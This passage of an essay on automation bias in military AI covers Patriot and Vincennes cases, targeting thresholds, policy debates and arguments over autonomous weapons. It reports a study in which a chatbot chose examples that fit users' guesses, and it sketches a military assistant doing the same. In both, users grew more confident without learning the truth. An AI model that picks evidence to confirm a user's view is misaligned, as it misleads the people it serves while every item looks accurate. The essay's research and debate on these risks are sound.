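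The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that crews need much better training, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise a machine that is nearly always right. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Taking decisions away from the machine has drawbacks too. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles, and none of them did any damage. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required the batteries to get permission for every shot, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to ask first.

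*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks for the causes of automation bias in users, technical design and organisations. All three mattered here. The Army had taught the operators to trust the system, so it is hard to call their trust a purely personal bias.

### How people put their assumptions back in

People decided how closely an object had to resemble a missile before Patriot's computer classified it as one. People influence every such system through the labels, thresholds and data they choose and the questions they ask.

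A label in training data can be a guess. A standing instruction aboard the Vincennes required the airliner to be labeled "unknown-assumed enemy" from the start. If engineers trained a program on records like this and treated the label as the correct answer, the program would learn the same assumption.

People can make opposite decisions from the same unbiased estimate if they use different thresholds. In the radar example, a program that correctly weighed the military code and the climb would put the chance of an attack at 31%. A captain who thought missing an attacker was as bad as shooting down an airliner should fire only above 50%. A captain who thought missing an attacker was nine times as bad should fire above 10%. Given the program's estimate, only the second captain would fire on the aircraft.

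Armies already make such choices. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system for identifying suspected combatants in Gaza, reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted.

The choice of data can matter as much, as with the program trained only on the aircraft that American forces had challenged.

International bodies have begun to discuss such problems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) notes that experts use "bias" in both neutral and value-laden senses. In August 2025 it published *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which covers autonomous weapons and decision-support systems (programs that help people choose targets). In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, a post on the International Committee of the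 Red Cross's blog, SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo (2025) complain that policy debates often mention bias but rarely examine how it causes harm or what to do about it.

Another SIPRI report from 2025 compares the two kinds of system and recommends that states explore a separate international process for decision support. This matters for automation bias because an operator who approved everything would satisfy a rule requiring a human decision. Hawley says that in air defence, people have treated little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting the requirement for human control.

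Kahn and colleagues report that by October 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons asks states to detect, correct or mitigate this bias as far as possible, but neither document shows which training works.

The disarmament campaigner Acheson (2025) argues in *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI* that AI amplifies human bias because small groups of programmers write the algorithms on the instructions of even fewer decision-makers. A few people's assumptions could spread through every copy of a program, but testers would have to measure whether a particular system strengthened, weakened or just repeated them.

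Fewer people may also be checking the results. Kahn and colleagues write that 20 people using Maven Smart System, an American targeting program, performed about as well as a unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also cite reports that American forces used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, getting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The faster pace leaves people less time to question a label or a threshold.

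### An assistant that chooses the examples

The user's question can bias the answer even if everything in the answer is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research showing that people often search for phrases like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would give a more balanced picture, and don't notice that their wording has affected the results.

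Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule with the help of GPT-5.1. As in Wason's task, everyone first saw 2, 4, 6, but here the rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another set of numbers, and they could revise both. After three rounds, the researchers compared each person's first and last ratings.

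They gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident, although very few of them found the rule. Random examples led to five times as many discoveries. Most people who saw them still failed, but they at least learned that they didn't know the rule. (More people in that group left without giving a final rating, so the exact difference in confidence is uncertain.)

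The mathematical part of the paper shows that this can happen to someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Suppose a user thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely to be the rule. Suppose also that ten sets of numbers fit the first rule and 100 fit the second, including those ten. If the chatbot picked sets at random from those that fit the true rule, any one of the ten would be ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. So when the chatbot shows 8, 10, 12, the user's odds rise to 10 to 1 in favour of the first rule. A second such example raises them to 100 to 1.

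But the chatbot chose these examples to fit the user's guess and could have shown them under either rule, so their real likelihood ratio was 1. The user did the arithmetic correctly but was wrong about how the chatbot chose its examples.

Suppose many users start out thinking two rules are equally likely, and half of them guess each rule. If the chatbot keeps choosing examples that fit each user's guess, half the users will become nearly certain of one rule and half of the other. Their average belief in each rule will stay at 50%, so the group will have learned nothing about which one is true.

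Flattery doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Batista and Griffiths told another version of the chatbot to praise the user's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, twice the share with the ordinary version. The ordinary version may have given unhelpful examples because its training rewarded agreement, or because it treated the user's guess as a request for supporting examples. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

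The task was also short and had low stakes, but Batista and Griffiths cite evidence of similar effects in more personal matters. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with agreeable AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people preferred the agreeable answers. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable AI made people surer they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Those studies concern opinions and relationships, where accuracy is hard to score, so the number task gives clearer evidence that confidence can rise without a gain in accuracy.

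An officer could have the same problem with a military assistant. If he said that a contact was an F-14 and asked for relevant reports, the assistant might select only those that fitted an F-14. Even if every report were accurate and he weighed each one correctly as he understood it, he would become too confident. To correct for this, he would need to know how the assistant had searched and what it had left out.

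### Is it enough to make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Arkin judges autonomous weapons against human performance, so by his standard a robot need not be perfect, or even free of scenario fulfillment. If it would mistake fewer airliners for attackers than a human crew would, insisting on the crew would mean accepting more deaths.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has long objected that robots lack the perception and understanding of a situation needed to tell civilians from combatants. Sparrow writes in *Robots and Respect* that a robot would have to distinguish, for example, a rifle from a folded umbrella, and a badly wounded soldier from one waiting in ambush. Even someone holding a rifle may not be taking part in the fighting. A machine that dealt perfectly with contrary evidence could still fail at these tasks, because it might not recognise the evidence.

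The philosopher Sparrow concedes that this objection is weaker in restricted settings and that robots might prove more reliable than people there. Few civilians are near a submarine battle, and tanks are fairly easy to recognise. But Flight 655 was in a commercial air corridor close to a naval battle, so a robot's success in submarine battles would not show that it could have identified the plane.

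Comparing the robots of the future with the crews of today is also unfair, because the same engineering could give people displays that show a climb clearly, or programs that count a repeated report only once. A future robot would have to do better than a crew with those tools. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that the crew might not use them well, so testers would need to compare people alone, the machine alone, and people using the machine.

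An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose ten ships encounter the same unusual kind of civilian flight. If each crew independently has a 2% chance of misreading it, the chance that five or more will do so is less than one in a million. If all ten ships use one program with a 1% chance of misreading it, they will make half as many mistakes on average, but there is a 1% chance that all ten will make the mistake together. Human crews can share errors too, as the Patriot operators' common training shows, but identical software makes this much more likely.

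Other critics would reject doing better than humans as the standard, even if robots made fewer mistakes of every kind. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. Sparrow argues that the right standard for deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians may be perfection. An army can't excuse killing two civilians for every ten combatants by saying that others typically kill three. Soldiers can choose not to attack civilians, so we can reasonably expect them always to comply, even though they often don't.

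This argument is strongest for deliberate killing. If a careful captain shoots down an airliner because his instruments are wrong, he has made a terrible mistake but may not have been negligent, since we don't usually expect anyone to perceive perfectly. Sparrow's point still applies to a commander who sends out a robot knowing that it will often mistake airliners for attackers, because the robot's errors don't excuse the decision to use it.

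Sparrow's other objection is about respect. Drawing on Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war people must treat their enemies as human beings. One reply is that a robot is only a tool, so the relationship is between the commander and the people killed. Sparrow thinks this reply has some force, since people already use cruise missiles against targets they can't identify individually. But he argues that the meaning of an act depends partly on shared social attitudes, as with the mistreatment of corpses, and that most people see killing by robot as deeply disrespectful. A lower error rate would not answer this objection, though a change in those attitudes might.

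The legal scholar Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that critics compare robots with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and does what he intends. Real soldiers have cognitive biases, tire and panic, especially in combat. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do.

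Heller is right that critics must compare machines with real people. But evidence that people reason badly doesn't show that a machine will reason better. To argue that it will, Heller relies on the rapid improvement of sensors and AI, but better sensors would not have helped the Patriot crew whose computer applied criteria that were too broad.

Heller also argues that people, not autonomous weapons, decide whom to kill, because the weapons carry out targeting rules that people have given them. This is a good answer to critics who treat the robot as a person, but it is less convincing for a trained network, because nobody wrote its rule for telling an airliner from a fighter. His argument also implies that removing the operator doesn't remove human bias, since the people who set the rules and approve the weapon can be biased. Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful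 human certification". A certifier who shared the designers' beliefs about the enemy could approve a bad assumption once, and every copy of the weapon would then act on it.
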